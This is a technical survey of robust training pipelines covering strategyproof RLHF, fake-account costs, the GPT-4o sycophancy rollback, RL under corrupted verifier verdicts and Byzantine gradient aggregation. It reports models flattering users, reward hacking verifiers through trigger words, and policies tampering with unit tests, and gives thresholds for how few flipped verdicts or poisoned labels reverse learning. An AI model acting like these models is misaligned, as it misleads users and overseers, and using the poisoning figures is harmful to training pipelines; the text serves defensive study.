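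Taking the median of each quality separately is strategyproof for individuals, meaning that no rater can bring the result closer to their target by misreporting alone, but a group sometimes can. Suppose three raters have the targets (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If they report honestly, the medians give (0, 0, 0), which is a distance of 1 from each target. If all three agree to report (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the result is about 0.82 from each target, so the honest medians can be a poor compromise.

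### Strategyproof RLHF

Raters can exaggerate their preferences even when they only choose between answers and don't give numerical scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values A only 0.1 more than B picks A 52.5% of the time. If they instead pick A every time, they appear to have a far stronger preference.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each have their own reward function, a weighted sum of known features. The pipeline is meant to find the policy with the highest average reward across raters, but a strategic rater labels pairs as if their own weights were different.

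They show that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under existing methods. Suppose one rater values only citations and another only brevity. Answer A offers half a unit of each, and answer B offers 0.75 units of citations and no brevity. A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so a method that maximises total reward picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like citations, A's total falls to 0.5 and B's stays at 0.75. The method then picks B, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater, also lets a rater gain by misreporting in a similar example.

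Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that even one strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Suppose nine raters value A at 1 each and B at 0, while the tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.1. If the tenth rater claims that B is worth 10, B gets the higher reported total and is chosen, which reduces the group's actual total from 9 to 0.1.

Their proposed method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

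1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each rater's labels, with a confidence set containing all the weights that are plausible given those labels.
2. Choose one plausible set of weights for each rater and take the median of each weight separately. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set of plausible medians.
3. Value each policy by the lowest reward it earns under any plausible median.
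4. Choose the policy with the highest such value.

Suppose three raters' estimated weights for citations are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, each accurate to within 0.3. The median estimate is 0.5, but the true median could be as low as 0.2. Even 0.2 is positive, so the policy includes citations. The third rater could claim a weight of 10 without changing the median.

With fewer labels, the estimates might be accurate only to within 0.6. The median could then be as low as −0.1, so the cautious policy leaves citations out even though all three raters like them. The second rater can now gain by exaggerating. If they choose cited answers often enough to raise their estimate to 3, the lowest plausible median becomes 1.4 and the policy includes citations again.

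This is why the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from misreporting is at most of the order of

κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons per rater. The factor κ is large when the rater's comparisons carry little information about some policy that the pipeline might choose. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 100 times as many comparisons from each rater, so the guarantee is weak for users who click a thumb once a month.

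The proof also assumes that the pipeline can adjust each feature independently. (Formally, the average feature values that policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions.) Raters then vote on each feature separately, and a rater who misreports can change the outcome only in the direction they don't want. Real features often compete. Suppose an answer has room for either citations or a worked example. Three raters value citations at 5, 0 and 10, and an example at 4, 6 and 6. The medians are 5 and 6, so the policy gives an example. The first rater slightly prefers citations, and can get them by claiming to value them at 7.

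### What honesty costs

Without such an assumption, making a method exactly strategyproof can lead to much worse results. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. The shared choice is worth 9.9 in total, while each favourite is worth only 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use cases like this to prove that any exactly strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: a deterministic strategyproof vote that can select three or more options must, in general, let one voter decide the outcome.

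For their own method, they bound the shortfall in average reward by terms of order

√(d ln(k/δ) / k) + k × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n),

with a further factor in the second term for how well the data cover the best policy. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second. Keeping the second term constant with ten times as many raters takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons from each.

The first term relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as raters are added. This happens if opinions are symmetric but can fail if they are skewed. If 70% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.23 but the median is −0.1, so the method suppresses a feature that is valuable on average, no matter how many raters join.

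In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of competing features by holding a separate vote on each question the model will face. Only the direction of each rater's preference counts, so exaggeration has no effect. One version picks a rater at random for each question and follows that person's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such rules are strategyproof if rewards are weighted sums of features, and that ordinary RLHF approaches one of them when raters always choose the answer they prefer. Such raters can't exaggerate because their choices are already as consistent as possible.

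That result can hold even though existing methods fail, because it describes a model that keeps giving both answers, at rates that reflect their support. In the examples where raters benefit from lying, the pipeline always takes the policy with the highest estimated reward. The result also assumes that the questions in training match those in use.

Here too, ignoring the strength of preferences can lower total reward. If a small group cares intensely and the majority leans slightly the other way, picking a rater at random usually follows the majority, and the loss in total reward can be arbitrarily large. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, including one of 2,387 people's preferences between language-model responses.

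### Limiting each account's influence

When many users each rate a few items, some items will have no honest ratings. A single hostile account can then set such an item's mean and median to any value. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a rule that satisfies L-Lipschitz resilience, which means that removing one account's ratings changes any item's score by at most L. F hostile accounts can thus move a score by at most F × L.

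For a single item, they achieve this with a quadratically regularised median, the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − score| over all raters.

The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the result towards zero, the default, like a spring. Suppose scores are measured from a neutral 5 out of 10 and L is 0.1. One hostile account that rates an otherwise unrated item at +5 moves it only to +0.1. Thirty honest ratings of +3 give a result of +3, and adding five hostile ratings of −5 lowers it to +2.5. With 40 honest ratings of +3, the same five hostile ratings have no effect. But an item with only ten honest ratings of +3 gets +1, so the rule underrates good items that few people have rated.

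Raters also use different scales, some harsh and others lenient. Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't fix this if people rate different items. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, four items have true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. After rescaling, the first group's scores are 0, ⅓ and 1, and the second group's are 0, ⅔ and 1. The third item gets a 1 from the first group, the same score that the fourth and best item gets from the second group.

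Their algorithm, Mehestan, uses the items that people have in common to correct this:

1. Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compare raters on pairs of items that both have scored, and adjust how widely each rater's scores are spread.
3. Compare them on individual shared items, and shift each rater's scores up or down.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each item with the regularised median.

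In the example, both groups score the two middle items equally far apart, so neither group's scores need further stretching. Adding ⅓ to the second group's scores gives the four items scores of 0, ⅓, 1 and 1⅓, which have the correct spacing. A hostile account could distort other people's scales in steps 2 and 3, so those steps also limit its influence.

The proof that Mehestan recovers a ranking on which everyone agrees requires many raters. It is enough for each item to have more than

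(8/L) × (largest difference between items / smallest difference)²

of them. With L at 0.1, the four-item example needs 1,280 raters per item, and halving L doubles that number. Mehestan's scores also have a narrow range, so an L of 0.1 is generous to attackers. Ten accounts could move an item by a full point, when only 1⅓ points separate the best and worst items.

Allouah and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 150 voters and 300 items. Setting L to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when everyone was honest but raised it considerably when some voters submitted the same random scores for every item. When ratings were very sparse, Mehestan did worse than stretching each person's scores and taking the median, because too few raters had items in common.

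Community Notes, in which users of the social network X rate one another's fact-checking notes, defends against manipulation by estimating each rater's leniency and viewpoint and favouring notes supported by people who usually disagree. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought helpful, even without coordinating, every note the system published was unhelpful. A filter that removes people who often disagree with the final decisions failed at the same point, because the bad raters had shifted those decisions.

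### The price of an account

Any limit on each account's influence fails if one person can open many accounts. In the example with three users, the one who wanted 8 could open two more accounts and report 8 from each. The reports would then be 3, 5, 8, 8 and 8, and the median would be 8. Every report matches its author's real opinion, so a rule that only discourages lying would not prevent this.

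An attacker needs εH/(1 − ε) fake accounts to make up a share ε of all accounts when H are honest. With 1,000 honest accounts, reaching 10% takes at least 112 fake ones. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, in the year to July 2025, sellers charged an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan for the text-message verification that a fake account needs.

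| Fake share of all accounts | Fake accounts needed | Cost at US prices | UK prices | Japanese prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | $14 | $5 | $261 |
| 10% | 112 | $29 | $11 | $552 |
| 25% | 334 | $87 | $33 | $1,647 |
| 50% | 1,000 | $260 | $100 | $4,930 |

These figures cover only verification, and some attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. At the lower rate, verifying 112 accounts would take about 533 attempts and cost $139 if the seller also charged for failed attempts. An attacker would also have to make the accounts behave plausibly. Still, a pipeline that gives every verified phone number an equal vote can't reasonably assume that fake accounts will stay below 10%.

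Operators can raise the price by counting something harder to get than accounts, such as paid subscriptions or verified identities. The researchers attribute Japan's high prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Lowering the per-account limit L helps much less, because an attacker can offset a tenfold reduction with ten times as many accounts, and honest users lose influence too.

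### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

Sincere ratings can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. No adversary was involved, unlike in Hillel and colleagues' experiments with poisoned feedback. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began a full rollback three days later.

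Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. This early assessment does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

User ratings can be a useful signal and still make a flattering answer beat a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 7 on the primary signal and the flattering one scores 6, while their average user ratings are 6 and 8. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by (1 − w) − 2w, or 1 − 3w. The flattering answer therefore wins once w exceeds one third, even if every rating is sincere. Using the median user rating instead of the average would not help if most users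 prefer the flattering answer.

The checks before release had this weakness too. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and the results, which included the same thumbs ratings, were favourable. Its other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural concerns even when user metrics look good.

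## Running reinforcement learning on corrupted verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers at every step, and the verdicts on those answers shape what it writes next. Random verifier errors usually slow learning without preventing it. But if the policy can learn to cause the errors, it may do so more and more often, until a fault that at first affected one answer in a thousand affects nearly all of them.

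### The learning threshold

A verifier passes some share of the correct answers and some share of the wrong ones. Youden's J, which W. J. Youden introduced in 1950, is the difference between the two shares:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate.

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. Cai and colleagues' language-model verifier, with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, has a J of 0.50.

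Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of J sets the direction of learning under GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. Whatever verdicts the rest of the group gets, a pass gives an answer a higher advantage than a fail would. Correct answers pass more often than wrong ones by exactly J, so their expected advantage is higher by J times a positive number. For large groups, the difference is

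J / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all answers that pass. When J is positive, correct answers become more likely and the policy improves. When J is zero, the policy drifts, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

Suppose again that the policy solves a quarter of its problems. With a perfect verifier, a correct answer has an expected advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. With Cai and colleagues' verifier, the figures are +0.76 and −0.25, so training still reinforces correct answers, but the signal is less than half as strong. More than half of the answers this verifier passes are wrong, but a wrong answer is still less likely to pass than a correct one.

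Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
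| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J in every case. At a J of 0.3, false positives harmed learning more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues connect this to a theorem about late training, but the theorem predicts faster convergence when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what they found.

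A more likely explanation is that some groups contain only wrong answers, as at least a third of the groups of eight did at the start of training. With correct verdicts, such a group provides no training signal. False negatives don't affect it, but random false positives reward some of its wrong answers over others, which adds noise to the training. In groups with only correct answers, false negatives add the noise instead, so they should do more harm once the policy is accurate.

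Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their results fit this explanation only partly, because the kind of random error that did more harm differed between the models. OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% accuracy with a perfect verifier, 87.4% with 50% random false positives and 80.0% with 50% random false negatives. Qwen3-1.7B did worse with false positives (82.2%) than with false negatives (84.1%).

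### Whether random errors lower the final accuracy

According to Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors slow learning but don't reduce final accuracy, as long as J is positive. At a J of 0.5, a policy would need roughly twice as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. Their experiments stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the results are consistent with equal final accuracy but don't establish it.

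The analysis also includes a common case in which the claim fails, where training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the learning signal, so a weaker signal leads to lower final accuracy. The same penalty stops the policy from collapsing completely when J is negative.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which used such a penalty and a fixed training budget, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points depending on the model, according to a survey by Gupta and Joshi. They add that the study left out a standard limit on the size of each update, which may have caused part of the loss.

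*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra computation could make up for a noisy verifier. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on verdicts.) The study trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics and varied the number of answers per problem. The accuracy gap caused by the noise persisted even with far more computation. More answers per problem make each update more precise but don't raise J. Because the extra computation went into more answers, the experiment leaves open whether many more training steps would have closed the gap.

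### When an adversary inverts the verdicts

An adversary who controls a random fraction ε of the verdicts does the most damage by failing every correct answer and passing every wrong one. The true-positive rate then shrinks to 1 − ε times its honest value. The false-positive rate shrinks in the same way but gains ε. J therefore becomes

(1 − ε)J − ε,

which reaches zero at

ε* = J/(1 + J).

This is the flip threshold of the mean, Δ/(S + Δ), with S = 1 and Δ = J. It is 44% for a verifier with a J of 0.8 and 33% for Cai and colleagues' language-model verifier. An adversary who doesn't know which answers are correct can only reverse the verifier's verdicts, some of which were already wrong. J then becomes (1 − 2ε)J, so learning reverses only when ε exceeds 50%.

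An adversary who can choose which verdicts to replace needs to replace far fewer. If less than half of the policy's answers are correct, the attack that replaces the fewest verdicts is to fail correct answers until they pass no more often than wrong ones. The share of all verdicts it must replace is J multiplied by the policy's accuracy.

| Verifier | J | Threshold for a random share of verdicts | Threshold for chosen verdicts, if 25% of answers are correct |
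|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 50% | 25% |
| Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker | 0.90 | 47% | 22% |
| Illustrative | 0.80 | 44% | 20% |
| Cai and colleagues' language-model verifier | 0.50 | 33% | 13% |
| Illustrative | 0.30 | 23% | 7.5% |

If only 5% of answers are correct, an adversary who chooses which verdicts to change can reverse learning from the language-model verifier by changing 2.5% of all verdicts. Hard problems are therefore the easiest to attack, especially early in training. As with preference labels, this threshold applies to each topic separately.

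### How many flipped verdicts models have tolerated

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report one of the highest tolerances in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the verdicts on all four of the policy's answers for a random share of the problems. With verdicts flipped on 40% of problems (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with no flips. At 50% (J = 0), training failed.

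Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, with accuracy falling to zero when 30% of problems were flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also showed in its results without flips. Their use of PPO may have contributed. PPO is an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group's average. When every answer to a flipped problem is wrong, PPO rewards all of them, while GRPO would ignore the group because its verdicts are identical.

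The Qwen result is also weaker evidence of tolerance than it appears. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answers, and the same model peaked at 70.2%. Most of the improvement on this test therefore didn't depend on accurate verdicts.

Researchers disagree about why. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames test problems that leaked into Qwen's training data. Gupta and Joshi quote its finding that a related Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that leaked data can't fully explain the result, because both Qwen and Llama improved with random rewards on logic tasks that suited them. It concludes that a model tolerates bad rewards on tasks it is already good at. If either explanation is right, the 40% figure may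 not carry over to a task where the verdicts have to teach the model something new.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested newer models on short Python problems. When they flipped the verdicts on whole groups of answers, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 percentage point of the score it reached with clean verdicts at flip rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, but did much worse at 40%. They had only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the true loss at 20% could be close to 3 points.

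At a 10% rate, flipping verdicts on individual answers lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points, while flipping whole groups lowered it by about 1 point or less. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that individual flips would barely matter. Plesner and colleagues point out that flipping a whole group exactly reverses every advantage in it, so at a flip rate of p the average signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one. Individual flips also create false differences between equally good answers. In a group of eight correct answers, at a 10% flip rate, at least one is marked wrong 57% of the time. Flipping the whole group has no effect in this case because all eight verdicts remain identical.

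In these code experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out over repeated passes, whereas a wrong answer key repeats the same error each time. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang that used a model's own wrong answers as the key. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026), whose blog presents the same research, says earlier studies found smaller losses partly because many of their supposedly wrong keys were correct.

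### Errors the policy can learn to cause

The threshold's derivation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. Real verifiers often pass wrong answers that have a particular feature, called a trigger, and the policy can learn to produce it. Gupta and Joshi call such an error exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

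Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that were perfect except that they also passed any answer containing a known trigger word. They trained models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, starting from about 20% accuracy. Without a trigger, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6%. It levelled off at 64.3% with the trigger "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python". OLMo3-7B followed the same pattern, with 54.3% for "Certainly" and 2.0% for "python".

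The two words had such different effects because each led Qwen to answer in a different way. Qwen learned to open with "Certainly!" and then solve the problem normally. These responses passed whether or not the answer was correct, so training no longer pushed Qwen to improve, but it didn't unlearn arithmetic. To use the word "python", Qwen wrote a short program and then made up the program's output. Training rewarded this habit until it replaced the correct method.

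To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They use correct verdicts to calculate the advantage of every answer, then average over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that those answers are better than the rest. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, including these four:

| Trigger | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
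|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. With the trigger "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually died out, because the policy learned to solve the problems first. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and caused a plateau.

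A trigger that works only some of the time can be harmless. When "python" produced a pass 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy never exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues calculate conditional advantage from correct verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A low conditional advantage therefore can't explain these results, although Gupta and Joshi's survey says it does.

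Pass rates offer a better explanation. A wrong answer with a 50% trigger passes half the time, so it beats an honest answer only while the policy solves fewer than half of its problems. Qwen was soon solving more than half, before the rare trigger had spread. An 80% trigger stays better than an honest answer until accuracy reaches 80%, which is close to the model's final level, and a trigger that always works is never worse than an honest answer.

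### Why the starting error rate predicts little

When a policy learns to use a trigger, it raises the contamination rate itself. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier passed any answer within a set tolerance of the correct number. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed and J had fallen from near 1 to near 0, so training stalled. With a tolerance of 10%, Qwen's final accuracy was 69.2%. Accepting errors on only one side of the correct number halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but final accuracy was even lower, probably because the policy learned to miss consistently in that direction.

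A low starting rate often delays a trigger's spread only briefly. Suppose each training step raises the odds that an answer contains the trigger by 10%. If 0.1% of answers contain it at the start, half will contain it after 73 steps. Starting at 0.01% adds only 24 steps. The delay matters if the policy learns the task in the meantime, as it did with the rarer triggers above.

A high initial error rate can also be misleading. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every answer in English, including nearly all correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned arithmetic later than usual, with little lasting loss of accuracy, but each had also picked up an unwanted habit.

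The outcome also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But an adversary could teach a policy the behavior that triggers such a fault before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Corrupting a small share of the earlier training data can therefore do more harm than corrupting many verdicts.

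Ordinary judges have similar faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy trained against a language-model judge reduced 94% of its outputs to the words "Thought Process:". In another, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved. Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether programs would pass their unit tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best true score was 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.90 using the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65 while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge had only one run, so the cause is uncertain, but both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, so the smaller judge's false positives are the more likely problem.

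Some faults of this kind don't grow. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of Python problems whose tests were too lenient. The policy's training scores were about 8 points too high, but the share of false positives didn't increase over 800 steps, and accuracy on other problems was unaffected. Presumably the errors had no common feature that the policy could learn.

### Remedies and the errors they address

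Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. The table shows the gaps in testing for four of these remedies.

| Remedy | Random errors | Wrong answer keys | False positives the policy can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the gradient | Helps | Fails | Not tested |
| Rechecking the answer keys | Not tested | Helps | Not tested |
| Hardening the judge | Not tested | Not tested | Prevents collapse, but new triggers still work |
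| Periodic trusted verdicts | Not tested | Not tested | Prevent collapse if frequent enough |

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to correct the gradient. The backward correction replaces each verdict, counted as 1 or 0, with

(verdict − false-positive rate) / J.

With the correction, a pass from their language-model verifier counts as 1.32 and a fail as −0.67, so correct answers average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction has to come after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it. Egashira and colleagues regard a correction at that point as effectively a change in the learning rate. It restores the strength of the signal but also magnifies the noise, tenfold when J is 0.1.

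The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a pipeline can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which also estimates the error rates first, reports gains of up to 6.7 points. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even with the true error rates. Any method that relies on measured error rates is also vulnerable to an adversary who behaves well during the measurement and attacks later.

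After their training runs collapsed, Li, Wu and Liu hardened their judges by training them to reject known triggers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. But a new search found other triggers that worked 9% to 31% of the time. By the comparison of pass rates above, a trigger that works 31% of the time would still be worth using on any problem the policy solves less often.

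Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. With one trusted step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. The same rate slowed the collapse caused by "python", but preventing it took trusted verdicts on every second step. With 256 answers per step and 500 steps, that is 64,000 trusted verdicts, which is practical when a program can check the answers but not when a person has to. In most cases the policy also kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty verifier then passed every answer and so gave no training signal, which left the policy learning only from the trusted steps.

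None of these experiments used a panel of judges. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested judge aggregation inside reinforcement learning, where the policy would search throughout training for a trigger that fools most of the panel.

Because the policy's answers keep changing, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. An operator worried about triggers would have to check more often, since the false-positive rate in Egashira and colleagues' experiment approached 100% within 50 steps. Each check can be small. If at least 10% of recently passed answers are wrong, a trusted review of 50 of them has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. A sharp rise in errors between checks is a reason to stop training, find the trigger and return to an earlier version of the policy.

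## Making the gradient step robust

A pipeline can also include defenses that act after the scores have been turned into training updates. Each update follows a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each model parameter. Researchers who train models across many machines have long studied what happens when some machines send false gradients. Much of their theory also applies to corrupted scores, because it doesn't depend on what produced the gradients.

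### From machines to sources of scores

In distributed training, a central server sends the current model to n workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its own data, and the server averages the gradients and updates the model. Up to f of the workers may be Byzantine, meaning they can send arbitrary gradients.

To use this theory, a pipeline computes a separate gradient from each source's scores, so a "worker" is the gradient from one judge, one group of raters or one shard of the data. If every judge scores the same answers, combining the scores first takes less computation because it requires only one gradient. Separate gradients are more useful when the sources score different answers, as groups of users usually do, because there are no matching scores to combine.

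The analogy between a hostile judge and a Byzantine worker is imperfect, because the judge supplies only scores, which the pipeline's own software turns into a gradient. The judge therefore has less freedom, so a different aggregation rule may be best.

### Three rules on five gradients

Suppose a model has two parameters and five workers send gradients for it. Four honest workers send (1, 3), (2, 1), (4, 4) and (5, 4), which average (3, 3). The fifth worker, which is hostile, sends (−18, −18). The mean of all five is (−1.2, −1.2), so the model moves in the opposite direction to the one the honest average would give.

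The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The first parameter's values are −18, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the second's are −18, 1, 3, 4 and 4, so the result is (2, 3). The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the other three, which gives (2.33, 2.67).

Krum, introduced in 2017, selects one whole gradient. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, describe it as follows:

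1. For each gradient, find the n − f gradients closest to it, counting the gradient itself.
2. Average the squared distances to them. This is the gradient's score.
3. Return the gradient with the lowest score.

The honest gradients score 8, 9, 6 and 9, and the hostile one scores about 633, so Krum returns (4, 4). MultiKrum, a variant, averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. If it keeps four, it recovers the honest mean exactly.

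| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−1.2, −1.2) | 5.94 |
| Krum | (4, 4) | 1.41 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 3) | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | (2.33, 2.67) | 0.75 |
| MultiKrum, keeping four | (3, 3) | 0 |

This ranking depends on the numbers chosen. The general guarantees bound a rule's squared error by its robustness coefficient, κ, times the honest spread. The honest spread is the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean (4 in this example). Bareilles and colleagues show that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

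With 100 workers, 10 of them hostile, that minimum is 0.125. Krum's κ is between 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's is between 0.5 and 2.6 if it keeps 90 gradients. Practitioners had preferred MultiKrum for years before Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust. The trimmed mean's κ shrinks in proportion to the hostile share, but the known coefficients for the coordinate-wise median and Krum do not, because a single honest gradient can be far from the average of the others.

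### When honest workers disagree

Because these guarantees scale with the honest spread, they weaken as honest workers disagree more. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, work out how much this lowers the breakdown point. They assume that the honest spread is at most

G² + B² × (length of the honest mean gradient)².

G measures the disagreement that remains even at the best model for the honest workers as a whole. B measures how fast disagreement grows with the gradient. They prove that no algorithm can offer a meaningful guarantee unless the hostile share of workers is below

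1/(2 + B²).

This is the usual one half when B = 0, and it falls to one third when B = 1 and one sixth when B = 2.

In the proof's hardest case, a few honest workers have losses that depend strongly on a parameter, while the other honest workers' losses barely depend on it. A hostile group the same size as the first group pushes the parameter the opposite way, and the algorithm cannot tell which of the two groups is honest. The remaining workers barely counteract either group, so the two possible answers can be arbitrarily far apart.

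The formula follows from counting the workers. If f of the n workers are hostile, f honest workers send a gradient g, and the other n − 2f honest workers send roughly zero, the honest spread is (n − 2f)/f times the squared length of the honest mean. Setting that ratio equal to B² gives f/n = 1/(2 + B²). At B = 1, a third of the workers are hostile, a third send g and a third send roughly zero. At B = 2, a sixth are hostile, a sixth send g and two thirds send roughly zero.

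Some harm remains below the breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues measure it by the squared length of the honest gradient after training, which would be zero if training had fully succeeded. Apart from a constant, no algorithm can guarantee less than

f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

At B = 1, the unavoidable error is 0.14G² if 10% of workers are hostile and 3G² if 30% are, so tripling the hostile share raises the error 21-fold.

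They also prove a matching upper bound. If κB² is below 1, gradient descent with a robust rule ends with an error of at most κG²/(1 − κB²), which equals the expression above when κ has its smallest possible value. They knew of no rule that achieves that value. Nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each gradient with the average of its nearest neighbours before applying the rule, gets within a constant factor of it, so the error is of the right order but the breakdown point is lower than the theoretical limit.

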